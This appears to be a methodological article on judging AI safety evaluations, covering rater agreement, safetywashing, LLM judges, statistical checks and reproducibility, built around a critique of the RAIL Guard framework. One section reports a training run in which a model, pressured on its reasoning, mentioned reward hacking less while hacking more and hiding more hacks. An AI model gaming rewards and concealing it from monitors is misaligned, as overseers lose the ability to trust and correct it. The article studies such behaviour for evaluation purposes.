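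Expert judgement can serve as a standard only if the experts agree with one another, and simple percentages exaggerate agreement. Suppose two compliance officers each read the same 100 answers from the chatbot, and each calls 90 of them safe and 10 unsafe. They give the same label to 84 answers, which sounds good. But two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

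*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

For the two officers, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, barely better than chance. The low value is fair because the officers agreed on only two of the 18 answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the raters are right. Two officers who trained with the same faulty manual could agree on everything.

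### Safety scores that track general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from a model's capability. They took 26 chat models' scores on a dozen ability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, to give each model a single ability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results.

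They then compared the models' order on ability with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
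| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts don't settle the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like further tests of ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to ability. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

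The formula can matter as much as the topic. A well-calibrated model that says it is 70% sure is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, the score reduces to:

*Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)*

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is always 99% sure and right 90% of the time gets a better score, about 0.10, because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and only 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

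A benchmark that correlates with ability can still be useful, since customers benefit from truthful answers whatever produces them. But researchers can't use it to show that a safety method added anything unless they test the same model with and without the method. A low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. This is consistent with a distinction Ren and colleagues had cautiously drawn between knowing what is right, which improves with ability, and tending to do it, which may not.

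Newer studies have also found that safety benchmarks often disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks labelled as measuring the same ability ranked models similarly, but those labelled as measuring the same safety concept did not. The researchers don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like safety may have several separate parts.

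In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. One of them, AgentHarm, correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with disguised harmful requests. AgentHarm therefore seems to measure compliance with harmful requests fairly consistently, which is narrower than "safety". A framework paper should name the behaviour it tested, and a buyer shouldn't assume that a good result on one safety benchmark implies a good result on another.

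### The same model in different surroundings

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that a score for a model can't establish how a product built on it will behave. They write this as:

*B = f(M, S, C)*

An AI system's behaviour depends on the model, the surrounding software (its instructions, memory, search tools and interface) and the context (the users, the task and the oversight). For example, two medical systems could use the same model. One might pass a question about drug interactions straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it answers. A test of the model alone would give both systems the same score, even though they behave differently.

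To see what benchmarks cover, two outside coders rated 16 of them on eight qualities, such as whether a benchmark tests how a model handles unclear requests or whether it remembers what a user said earlier. They gave 0 if a quality was absent, 1 if the benchmark touched on it and 2 if the benchmark measured it explicitly. The coders agreed on 120 of 128 ratings, for a kappa of 0.87.

None of the 16 benchmarks scores whether an output helps the user check it, for example by stating assumptions, uncertainty or sources. For the user's control over how the model reaches its answer, τ-bench got a 1 and the rest got 0. The coders disagreed about checking only once, when one of them gave HELM a 1 for its explanation metrics. HELM's final rating was 0 because the team resolved doubtful cases downwards. The team took the rubric's eight qualities from research on how people work with computers, and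 acknowledges that a rubric from another field would have produced a different audit.

The audit also shows that a test built from realistic data can still be unrealistic. WildBench draws on over a million real conversations with chatbots but scores only a single response in each task. Readers should therefore check what a benchmark scores as well as where its data come from.

Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether the surrounding software matters in practice. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Two coders rated the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. These are the average ratings, out of 2, for helping users check the answer. They cover the 12 questions that left out necessary details:

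| Added instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The instructions to support checking raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 questions and made no difference to GPT-4o's scores. Llama scored worse with them than with no added instructions, although the differences among its four averages could be due to chance. A framework that included these instructions would look completely effective in a paper that tested only Claude and useless in one that tested only GPT-4o.

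The test is small, with 12 transcripts behind each average, and GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026. The coders also discussed their early disagreements, tightened the definitions and rated the same transcripts again, so their final agreement is probably higher than it would be on new ones. Kappa needs careful reading too, because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. On GPT-4o's 60 transcripts, the coders agreed 53 times about asking for clarification and 52 times about letting the user steer, yet kappa was 0.82 for clarification and 0.64 for steering. Most transcripts scored 0 for steering, which made chance agreement more likely and lowered kappa.

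The ratings don't show that users would catch more errors. Claude offered almost as much help with checking on questions that already included all the details (0.75) as on those that didn't (0.79), and the rubric can't distinguish useful caveats from needless ones.

The paper also prints a sample conversation in which GPT-4o, instructed to support checking, gives its confidence, its assumptions and several ways to verify the answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues say clearly that the sample did not come from the blinded test. Readers who saw only the sample would expect the instructions to work on GPT-4o, which is a good reason to distrust single examples in framework papers.

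They recommend that authors replace "the model is aligned" with a sentence that names the model, the software around it, the context and the qualities tested, and write "not measured" where that is true. A framework paper would need one short table to do this.

### The case for LLM judges, and its limits

About 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring, mainly because human rating takes so long. For example, scoring RAIL Guard's 4,276 outputs on eight dimensions requires 34,208 ratings, which would take one person about 570 hours at a minute each.

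LLM judges can also look for things that simpler measures miss. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for signs that companies had built their own undisclosed policies into their models, such as avoiding certain political topics. One of their methods converts each answer into a list of numbers and measures how far a model's answers are from those of other models. This distance shows that answers differ but not how, so they added LLM judges instructed to look for evasion, refusal and slanted framing.

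Arbabi and Kerschbaum summarise the known weaknesses of judges. A judge may score the same text differently on a second reading, or when someone rewords its instructions. Its reasoning is hard to inspect, and it may favour text written by itself or a related model. They took several precautions that framework authors could copy:

- They used two judge models and kept both out of the set of models under comparison.
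- They tried rating scales with 2, 4, 7 and 10 points to see whether the choice affected the results.
- They compared the judges' findings with those of the numerical method, which works in a completely different way.
- They used medians instead of averages, because the step from "neutral" to "slightly evasive" may not be the same size as the step from "evasive" to "censored".

Using more judges helps less than it might seem to, because judges share mistakes. Kohli's panel of nine was worth only about two independent votes. A judge's decisions therefore need to be compared with people's on the task at hand. Bean and colleagues used a small language model to screen papers for their review and compared its decisions with human labels on 50 papers, where it reached an F1 of 84%. Experts then checked every paper it let through, so the only mistakes that could still affect the review were relevant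 papers the model had rejected.

Scores from an LLM judge are easiest to defend when they are based on a clear criterion, such as whether an answer names a source, and people have checked a sample of them. They are much weaker evidence when they rest only on the LLM's judgment of whether an output is "responsible".

### What the RAIL score measures

In RAIL Guard's repair experiment, the same scoring system selects the outputs to repair, supplies the criticisms that guide the rewriting, and determines whether the repair worked. Any bias in the system affects all three steps. If it scores disclaimers too highly, it will flag answers without them, criticize their absence, and pass the answers once they are added. The high success rates show that rewriting can produce answers that the system passes, but they are weak evidence that the answers became more responsible.

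Verma and colleagues did not study how the scores compare with human judgements, leaving that to future work. Their results contain several clues about what the score measures, and most are discouraging.

Besides the LLM judge, RAIL Guard has a quick mode that uses small classifiers and fixed checks. Both modes are meant to measure the same eight dimensions, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.456. Squaring this gives 0.21, so one mode accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The scores fall in a narrow range, which tends to lower correlations. Verma and colleagues suggest that the modes capture complementary information. That may be so, but we would normally expect two measures of the same quality to agree. The paper also reports an extremely small p-value, which shows only that the modes are related.

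Most outputs failed on transparency (93.0%), accountability (92.8%) and inclusivity (82.5%). Verma and colleagues call these "structural" weaknesses of language models that need changes in architecture. But the scale may require things that a good answer often doesn't need. Transparency includes citing sources, accountability includes support for audits, and inclusivity includes a diversity of perspectives. Someone who asks for code to sort a list has little use for diverse perspectives, and code had the highest overall failure rates of any domain.

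None of the three dimensions improved after rewriting, and accountability got worse, even though the safety-tuned model had instructions to satisfy all eight. Perhaps models can't do better, or perhaps the judge gives low marks to almost any answer. Verma and colleagues could test this by asking specialists to write ideal answers to 50 of the prompts and then scoring them. If most of the ideal answers failed too, the scale would be the problem.

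Average usefulness fell sharply under server rewriting, but user impact, one of RAIL's eight dimensions, improved under every repair method. User impact includes helpfulness and whether people can act on the answer, so two scores for nearly the same quality moved in opposite directions, and at least one of them is misleading.

The usefulness score may also be biased, because GPT-5.2 assigned it and was one of the four models tested. GPT-5.2 graded its own text when it repaired its outputs, but another model's text when the server rewrote them. A preference for its own text could exaggerate the drop in usefulness, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, since many of the outputs came from the other three models.

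The scoring system also reports its confidence in each output's score. An output "fails" if the same system gives it a low score. Outputs in the lowest quarter for confidence failed 26.2% of the time, compared with 0.56% in the highest quarter. Verma and colleagues conclude that the confidence scores are well calibrated, but checking calibration requires an outside standard, such as whether experts agree that the output is bad.

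A good score on text did not predict safe actions. GPT-5.3 failed less often than GPT-5.2 on text (9.4% against 17.0%), but as an agent it took unsafe actions about twice as often. The two models with the lowest failure rates on text, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.3, had the highest rates of unsafe action. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but Verma and colleagues sensibly advise treating text and actions as separate concerns.

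In the experiment on agents, three people agreed on which scenarios were safe and which were unsafe, so the results don't depend on RAIL Guard's evaluation of its own work. This makes them more trustworthy than the repair experiment's results, even though the improvements look much smaller.

### Better scores and hidden behaviour

Pressure to improve a score can weaken its connection with the behaviour it is meant to measure. Google found an example in a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The behaviour was reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a good score, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

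Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the terms in the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking.

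If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google could detect the change because it had a second indicator, based on the solutions themselves.

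RAIL Guard doesn't train the model that rewrites, so the pressure to satisfy the judge is weaker than it would be in training. Still, making up to three attempts against the same judge will favour text that the judge scores highly, whether or not the text is better. Researchers can protect against this by keeping at least one measure that isn't used during rewriting. A judge from another company would help, but human raters would be better.

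For RAIL Guard, this study would be fairly small. The team could mix 100 original outputs with 100 rewritten ones and give them to two specialists in the relevant fields, without revealing the scores or which outputs had been rewritten. The specialists would rate each output on the eight dimensions and say whether they would send it to a customer. At ten minutes per output, the work would take about 67 hours between them. If they preferred the originals, the 96.9% success rate would mean only that the rewritten outputs pass the judge's evaluation.

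## Checking the counts, the uncertainty and the sample size

Even with a sound measure, a difference between two results can be luck. With the published table and a calculator, a reader can usually get a fair idea of how likely that is:

1. Turn the percentages back into counts.
2. Put an interval around each difference.
3. Correct for the number of tests.
4. Work out how small an effect the study could have detected.
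5. Ask whether the cases are independent of one another.

### Recovering the counts

A percentage of a small group can take only certain values. For example, 37% of a group of 20 people can't agree with something, because 7 people are 35% and 8 are 40%. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) uses the same principle to check published averages of whole-number answers. The check multiplies the average by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by the number of people again. If the result, rounded to the same number of decimal places, doesn't match the published average, something is wrong. For example, 28 people can't have an average rating of 5.19, because a total of 145 gives 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21.

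Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 psychology articles, and 36 of them contained at least one impossible number. They requested the data behind the 21 most worrying articles. For nine of these, the original researchers supplied data or checked the figures themselves, and all nine articles had reporting errors. Several gave the wrong sample size.

The same thing seems to have happened in RAIL Guard's agent table. Its caption gives 1,600 runs per condition, or 400 for each of the four models. The table lists Gemini's unsafe rate without a guardrail as 9.6%, which is impossible with 400 runs, because 38 unsafe runs would be 9.5% and 39 would be 9.75%. Three other rates in the table are also impossible with 400 runs, however they are rounded.

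All 16 rates are multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 cases per model, or 1,000 per condition. The other 600 runs were presumably harmless requests, where the agent had nothing unsafe to do. These counts are inferred, but other numbers in the paper support them. The rates for the five domains all end in .0 or .5, which fits 200 cases per domain and again makes 1,000. The rates for completed tasks and false alarms all fit 600 cases. Verma and colleagues state that their scenarios are public, so anyone could check these numbers by counting the scenarios.

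On this reading, there were 106 unsafe actions with no guardrail, 81 with the text check, 77 with the action check, and 71 with the action check and plan revision.

A failed GRIM test is not evidence of fraud, and the critic can be wrong. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over a study of smell and attraction, in which a critic treated each person's score as a single rating when it was the average of two or three. With the right denominator, some of the "impossible" averages became possible. RAIL Guard's mistake may be only in the caption.

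Recovering counts also leads a reader to check other figures. Verma and colleagues report task completion of 70% to 71% in their text but 34% to 38% in a chart caption. They may have used different denominators, but they don't explain the difference.

Papers on classifiers allow a stricter version of the test, because accuracy and similar scores all depend on the same few counts. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, check whether any set of counts could produce all the reported scores. Their software paper, *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023), gives an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. When the accuracy is changed from 0.8464 to 0.8474 and the other scores stay the same, no set of counts can produce them all. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) found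 demonstrable mistakes in 22 of 49 papers on predicting software defects, mostly in counts that didn't add up.

### Putting an interval around a difference

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. For the difference between two rates *p₁* and *p₂*, from *n₁* and *n₂* independent cases, it is approximately:

*(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]*

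The square root is the standard error. Dividing the difference by it gives a number that any statistics program can convert into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the safeguard did nothing. These are the results for RAIL Guard, with 1,000 cases per condition:

| Compared with no guardrail | Fall in unsafe rate, in points | 95% interval | p-value reported | p-value recomputed |
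|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text check | 2.5 | 0.0 to 5.0 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| Action check | 2.9 | 0.4 to 5.4 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| Action check and revision | 3.5 | 1.0 to 6.0 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The recomputed p-values are close to the reported ones, which is more evidence that each condition had 1,000 cases. With 1,600 cases per condition, the last p-value would have been about 0.0005.

A similar calculation for the abstract's 33% reduction gives an interval from about 11% to 50%. The fullest version of RAIL Guard probably prevents some unsafe actions, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the improvement is modest or very good.

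### Correcting for several tests

If a safeguard does nothing, a test at the usual 0.05 threshold will still give a significant result one time in twenty. With three such independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The chance is somewhat lower here because all three comparisons use the same baseline.

Holm's correction brings the chance back to 5% or less. Put the p-values in order, multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stop at the first result above 0.05. For RAIL Guard:

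- Action check and revision: 0.007 × 3 = 0.021, which is significant.
- Action check: 0.027 × 2 = 0.054, which is not, so the procedure stops here.
- Text check: not significant, as before.

Only the fullest version holds up. The 0.054 deserves little weight, because the recomputed p-value is just under 0.05. Verma and colleagues' headline result holds up, but they call the action check "statistically significant" without saying that it is borderline.

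The number of tests should include every test the researchers ran, even those not mentioned in the abstract. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a free program for comparing language models, applies Holm's correction to every pairwise comparison by default.

### What the study could have detected

Plan revision most distinguishes RAIL Guard from a system that only blocks, so its separate effect matters. Adding it to the action check lowered the unsafe rate by 0.6 percentage points, from 7.7% to 7.1%. The 95% interval for this reduction runs from −1.7 to 2.9 points, so revision might prevent a good share of the remaining unsafe actions or cause more.

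To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two rates, a study needs about this many cases in each condition:

*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Detecting a difference between 7.7% and 7.1% requires roughly 30,000 cases, thirty times what the researchers had. The sample size formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

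Using the formula in reverse shows that, with 1,000 cases and a starting unsafe rate of 10.6%, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if it was about 3.5 points or more. A fall that large would eliminate a third of all unsafe actions. If the text check lowered the rate by 2.5 points, an experiment of this size would find a significant result only about half the time. The check's p-value of 0.060 is therefore a poor reason to conclude that it doesn't work.

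Claims of "no effect" also need to be checked against the uncertainty and the sample size. The abstract states that the checks had "zero impact on task completion". Completion rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.3%, but with 600 harmless cases per condition, the confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 6. A bank therefore can't use this experiment to rule out losing 4% of its legitimate transactions.

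### Cases that are not independent

The researchers gave the same 250 scenarios to the same four models under every condition, which produced 1,000 cases per condition. The calculations so far wrongly treat those cases as independent.

Reusing scenarios across conditions makes the comparison more precise, because a scenario's difficulty is the same with or without the guardrail and cancels out. If the fullest version of RAIL Guard never turned a safe run into an unsafe one, for example, the interval for its 3.5-point fall would shrink to about 2.4 to 4.6. But if a scenario tends to produce unsafe runs in all four models, its four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and treating them as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

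One calculation deals with both problems. For each scenario, count how many models acted unsafely without the guardrail, subtract the number that did so with it, and divide by four. If three models were unsafe before and one after, the scenario's difference *d* is 0.5. The standard error of the average difference is then:

*√[sum of (d − average d)² ÷ (n × (n − 1))]*

Here *n* is 250, the number of scenarios. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired and clustered calculations for AI evaluations generally. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative, a mixed-effects model that simultaneously compares the language models and estimates how much results vary between groups of related questions.

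The published table doesn't contain the scenario-level results, but its totals show that even the most favourable paired analysis would not make the gain from revision significant. Compared with the action check alone, adding revision meant two fewer unsafe actions for GPT-5.2, two fewer for Claude, four fewer for Gemini and two more for GPT-5.3. At least eight cases must therefore have improved and at least two must have got worse. Ten coin tosses would split eight to two or more unevenly 11% of the time, and any other arrangement that fits the table makes the evidence weaker.

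The improvement is also concentrated in one domain. Unsafe actions on files and databases fell from 43 to 21, which accounts for 22 of the 35 that the fullest version prevented. In the other four domains, the count fell from 63 to 50, a difference that chance could easily produce. Setting aside the best domain after seeing the results is a little unfair. Still, if many of the 50 file and database scenarios are variations on a few ideas, the headline result depends on much less evidence than 1,000 cases would suggest.

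### When the count is zero

Verma and colleagues report that unsafe access to healthcare data "dropped to 0.0%" with plan revision, apparently 0 of 200 cases. The usual confidence interval formula fails here because it gives a range of zero width, which would wrongly imply certainty that the agents would never access the data unsafely.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no unsafe action in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is known as the rule of three. With 0 unsafe actions in 200 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. But the 200 cases are 50 scenarios, each run on four models. If only the 50 scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 6%, which is far too high for a hospital to treat as zero. The counts for the other domains also leave at most 11 unsafe healthcare cases (5.5%) with no guardrail, so the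 rate was already low.

There were also no cases in the paper of an agent switching to a different unsafe action, in 31 attempts at revising a plan. Verma and colleagues contrast this with failed text repairs, 12.4% of which made the output worse, and suggest that revising plans is safer than rewriting text. But by the rule of three, 0 of 31 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. The repairs that made the output worse are 4.9% of all 426 attempted repairs, which is well below that limit.

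Very small counts also need care, because the usual formula for uncertainty can give impossible values. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) found that two of 101 papers contained garbled phrases such as "novel insects" for "new bugs", a sign of fake research. The usual formula would put the true share between −0.7% and 4.7%. They used an exact method instead, which gives 0.2% to 7%.

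### Running the same test again

An AI agent can act differently each time it gets the same task. Verma and colleagues ran each scenario once per model and condition, so some of the differences in their table may come from this variation alone. A rate near 7% over 1,000 runs could have a standard deviation of up to 0.8 percentage points from this variation, which is more than the gain from plan revision.

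Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between runs on 500 programming tasks. They ran each combination of model, software and settings ten times. The gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero did not eliminate the variation.

An average can also hide how unreliable an agent is. One of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on a typical attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. In a safety test, the equivalent of the 15.5% figure is the share of scenarios in which the agent stays safe every time. A company whose agent will meet the same kind of request every day needs that figure, which requires repeated runs.

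### How often papers report any of this

Few AI evaluations report their uncertainty. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Among the papers from 2019 to 2023 that Destefanis and colleagues audited, 46 of 101 used significance tests, and only 28 of those corrected for multiple tests. The typical number of tests was 24, which would produce at least one false positive 71% of the time if the tests were independent and none of the effects were real. Only 32 of the 83 papers where variability was relevant reported how much their results varied, and the audit found no improvement over the five years.

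Reported confidence intervals can also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, an interval labelled 95% would contain the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time.

LLM judges add an error that a larger sample won't fix. A judge can agree closely with people overall and still score one method slightly too high, perhaps because it gives longer answers higher scores. With enough scores, that slight bias becomes statistically significant. Arawjo (2026) warns researchers in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* never to run tests directly on raw judge scores, and shows that high agreement with people doesn't make this safe. Researchers can correct the whole analysis by having people score a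 random subset and using those scores to estimate the judge's bias. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

This matters more for RAIL Guard's rewriting experiment than for its agent table. Verma and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for every comparison of RAIL scores between repair methods. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the differences, but the judge's preferences could still explain them.

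### Small studies as exploration

Not every study needs 30,000 cases. Small experiments need few resources and help researchers decide what to test properly. Herrmann and colleagues argue that researchers present most machine learning experiments as confirmation when they are really exploratory, meaning that they look for patterns worth testing. On this view, a small sample is not a fault in a paper that describes its findings as leads. Verma and colleagues do this in places, warning that their samples for education and customer support are small, but they also base deployment advice on the agent table.

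Their finding about Claude shows how the two kinds of study fit together. Claude acted unsafely in 6 of 250 cases with the text check and 17 of 250 with the action check. The p-value is about 0.02, but this is the most striking result among four models, and multiplying by four to correct for that gives about 0.07. The explanation that Claude rarely acts after refusing in words is plausible, and a company that uses Claude has good reason to look into it. To confirm it, researchers would name this one comparison in advance and write new scenarios. If the true gap is as large as in the table, about 350 dangerous scenarios under each check would give an 80% chance of detecting it. They should plan for more, because regression to the mean will probably shrink the gap.

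## Reproducing the results, and what checklists achieve

A reader with a calculator can spot an impossible percentage in a published table, but to find a bug in the program that produced the table, someone outside the project has to rerun the study with whatever the authors have released.

*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024), a review of 101 papers, notes that a successful rerun can still repeat a basic error in the original experiment. But it does show that the original researchers accurately reported what their system did, and a buyer needs to know at least that before considering whether the result matters.

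### What authors need to release

Frameworks need a fuller release than single methods because every stage can change the result. The appendix to *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for science that uses machine learning, describes two researchers who examined a flawed paper on predicting suicidal thoughts. They could not pinpoint where the errors came from because the original authors had not released the code for the stage that selected the variables.

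For a framework with several stages, a full release has eight parts:

| What to release | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| Code for every stage, and for the experiment itself | A description in words leaves out decisions that affect the result |
| Every prompt, including the judge's and the rewriter's | A judge with different instructions is a different measure |
| Exact model versions, and the dates of the runs | A company can change the model behind a name |
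| Settings, such as temperature, weights, pass marks and retries | A slightly higher pass mark can multiply the failure rate |
| Test cases, with a note of who used which ones during development | Without the note, nobody can tell whether the test was fair |
| Raw outputs from each stage | Others can score them again without running any model |
| Scoring rules, and the program that turns scores into tables | Others can trace a wrong number to its source |
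| Instructions to human reviewers, with each person's answers | Others can follow the same procedure and calculate agreement |

Raw outputs are probably the most useful item on this list for the effort it takes to release them. Outsiders can rescore the answers with a second judge, or give a hundred of them to a specialist, without needing the original models. If a team releases only average scores, outsiders can check little beyond the arithmetic.

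Some teams can't release everything. Outputs from a hospital, for example, may contain patients' details. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) accepts privacy as a good reason for withholding data. It recommends that sharing be the default, that authors explain any exception, and that conferences may reject a paper if the explanation is poor.

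### Models that change or disappear

Many frameworks depend on hosted models, which run on a company's servers. Researchers can query these models but don't have a copy. The company can update a model without changing its name, adjust the filters around it, or withdraw it. Gundersen and colleagues warn that results from such models may be almost impossible to reproduce independently, and that outsiders can't work out what caused an effect without the code and training data.

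A change to a provider's content filter could alter the results of RAIL Guard's first experiment. Verma and colleagues planned 4,800 outputs and evaluated 4,276. Most of the missing ones were GPT-5.2's answers on code and customer support, which came back empty or malformed, and they attribute this to content filtering in OpenAI's service. If OpenAI relaxed that filter, a rerun could gain up to 400 outputs, half of them in code, the domain with the highest failure rates. The overall failure rate might then rise even though neither the model nor RAIL Guard had changed.

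Researchers can reduce this problem in three ways. They can save every output with its date and the most specific version name the company offers. They can send the same twenty prompts at the start and end of the study to check whether the model changed in between. They can also repeat the experiment on at least one open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep.

For an organisation choosing a framework, a new test on the model it plans to use is more useful than an exact rerun on a model it can no longer buy. If the new result is worse, the outputs from the original test still help show whether the change of model caused the drop or the original report was wrong.

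### What RAIL Guard releases

According to their data statement, Verma and colleagues release software libraries in two programming languages, the 1,200 prompts, the 400 agent scenarios and all evaluation scores from the three experiments. The paper also gives the temperature (0.7), the length limit (1,024 tokens) and the system prompt for the four models under test. If the scores are complete, anyone can compare the agent conditions scenario by scenario, which the published table doesn't allow.

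The abstract describes the system as available through open-source software, but according to the documentation for the *RAIL Score Python SDK*, the library is a client for the company's online service. A user needs a key to send text to the service and receive scores. The judge that scores the text and the safety-tuned model that rewrites answers both run on the company's side, so the open-source code doesn't include them.

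| To repeat | Others can get | Neither the paper nor its data statement lists |
|---|---|---|
| The statistics | All evaluation scores | The program that produced the tables |
| The answers of the four models | Prompts and settings | Exact model versions and the dates of the runs |
| The scoring | The company's current service | The judge's name, version and instructions |
| Server rewriting | The company's current service | The rewriting model's name and full instructions |
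| A check by human experts | The prompts | The original and rewritten answers |
| The agent experiment | The 400 scenarios | The program that ran the agents, and each annotator's labels |

An outsider also can't be sure that today's service measures what the paper measured. In the paper, transparency includes citing sources, while the library's documentation describes it as clear reasoning, honesty about limitations and no deceptive framing. Accountability in the paper includes acknowledging the AI's role, while the documentation lists traceable reasoning, explicit assumptions and error signals. Nearly all outputs failed on these two dimensions, so a change in either definition could alter the results a lot. The judge may still be the same, with only the descriptions reworded.

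The library lets users set their own weights for the eight dimensions, so anyone rerunning the evaluation would also need the paper's weights. A company has commercial reasons to keep its rewriting model private, but it could still publish the judge's instructions and the output texts, and keep a frozen version of the service running for anyone who wants to check the paper.

### How often reproduction succeeds

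Gundersen and colleagues set out to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, as ranked in January 2018. Eight of the 30 required new data or special hardware, so they attempted the other 22, spending up to 40 hours on each. They ran the original code where authors had shared it and otherwise wrote their own from the paper's description. They did not contact the original authors because they believed a paper and its materials should be enough.

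| Result | Code and data available | Only data available |
|---|---|---|
| Every completed experiment agreed with the paper | 5 | 1 |
| Some agreed | 1 | 4 |
| None agreed | 1 | 5 |
| The team could not complete any experiment | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 15 |

The team reproduced at least part of six of the seven papers with code (86%) and five of the 15 without it (33%). This large difference comes from a small sample. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06, and the 95% confidence interval for the 86% rate is about 42% to nearly 100%. Authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

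The standard for "reproduced" was generous here as well. A paper counted as a full success if every experiment the team finished agreed with it. For the five successful papers with code, the team finished between 10% and 86% of the experiments. One paper with 68 experiments counted as a partial success because one of the eight experiments the team finished agreed with it.

Vague writing was the most common obstacle. Gundersen and colleagues recorded 69 problems of 20 types, and 24 were ambiguous descriptions of the method, the experiment or their implementation in code. But the team still reproduced many papers with ambiguous descriptions. Problems with data were more serious. The team failed to reproduce any of the five papers whose online dataset did not match the one described, or any of the four whose authors had not explained how they divided the data for training and testing.

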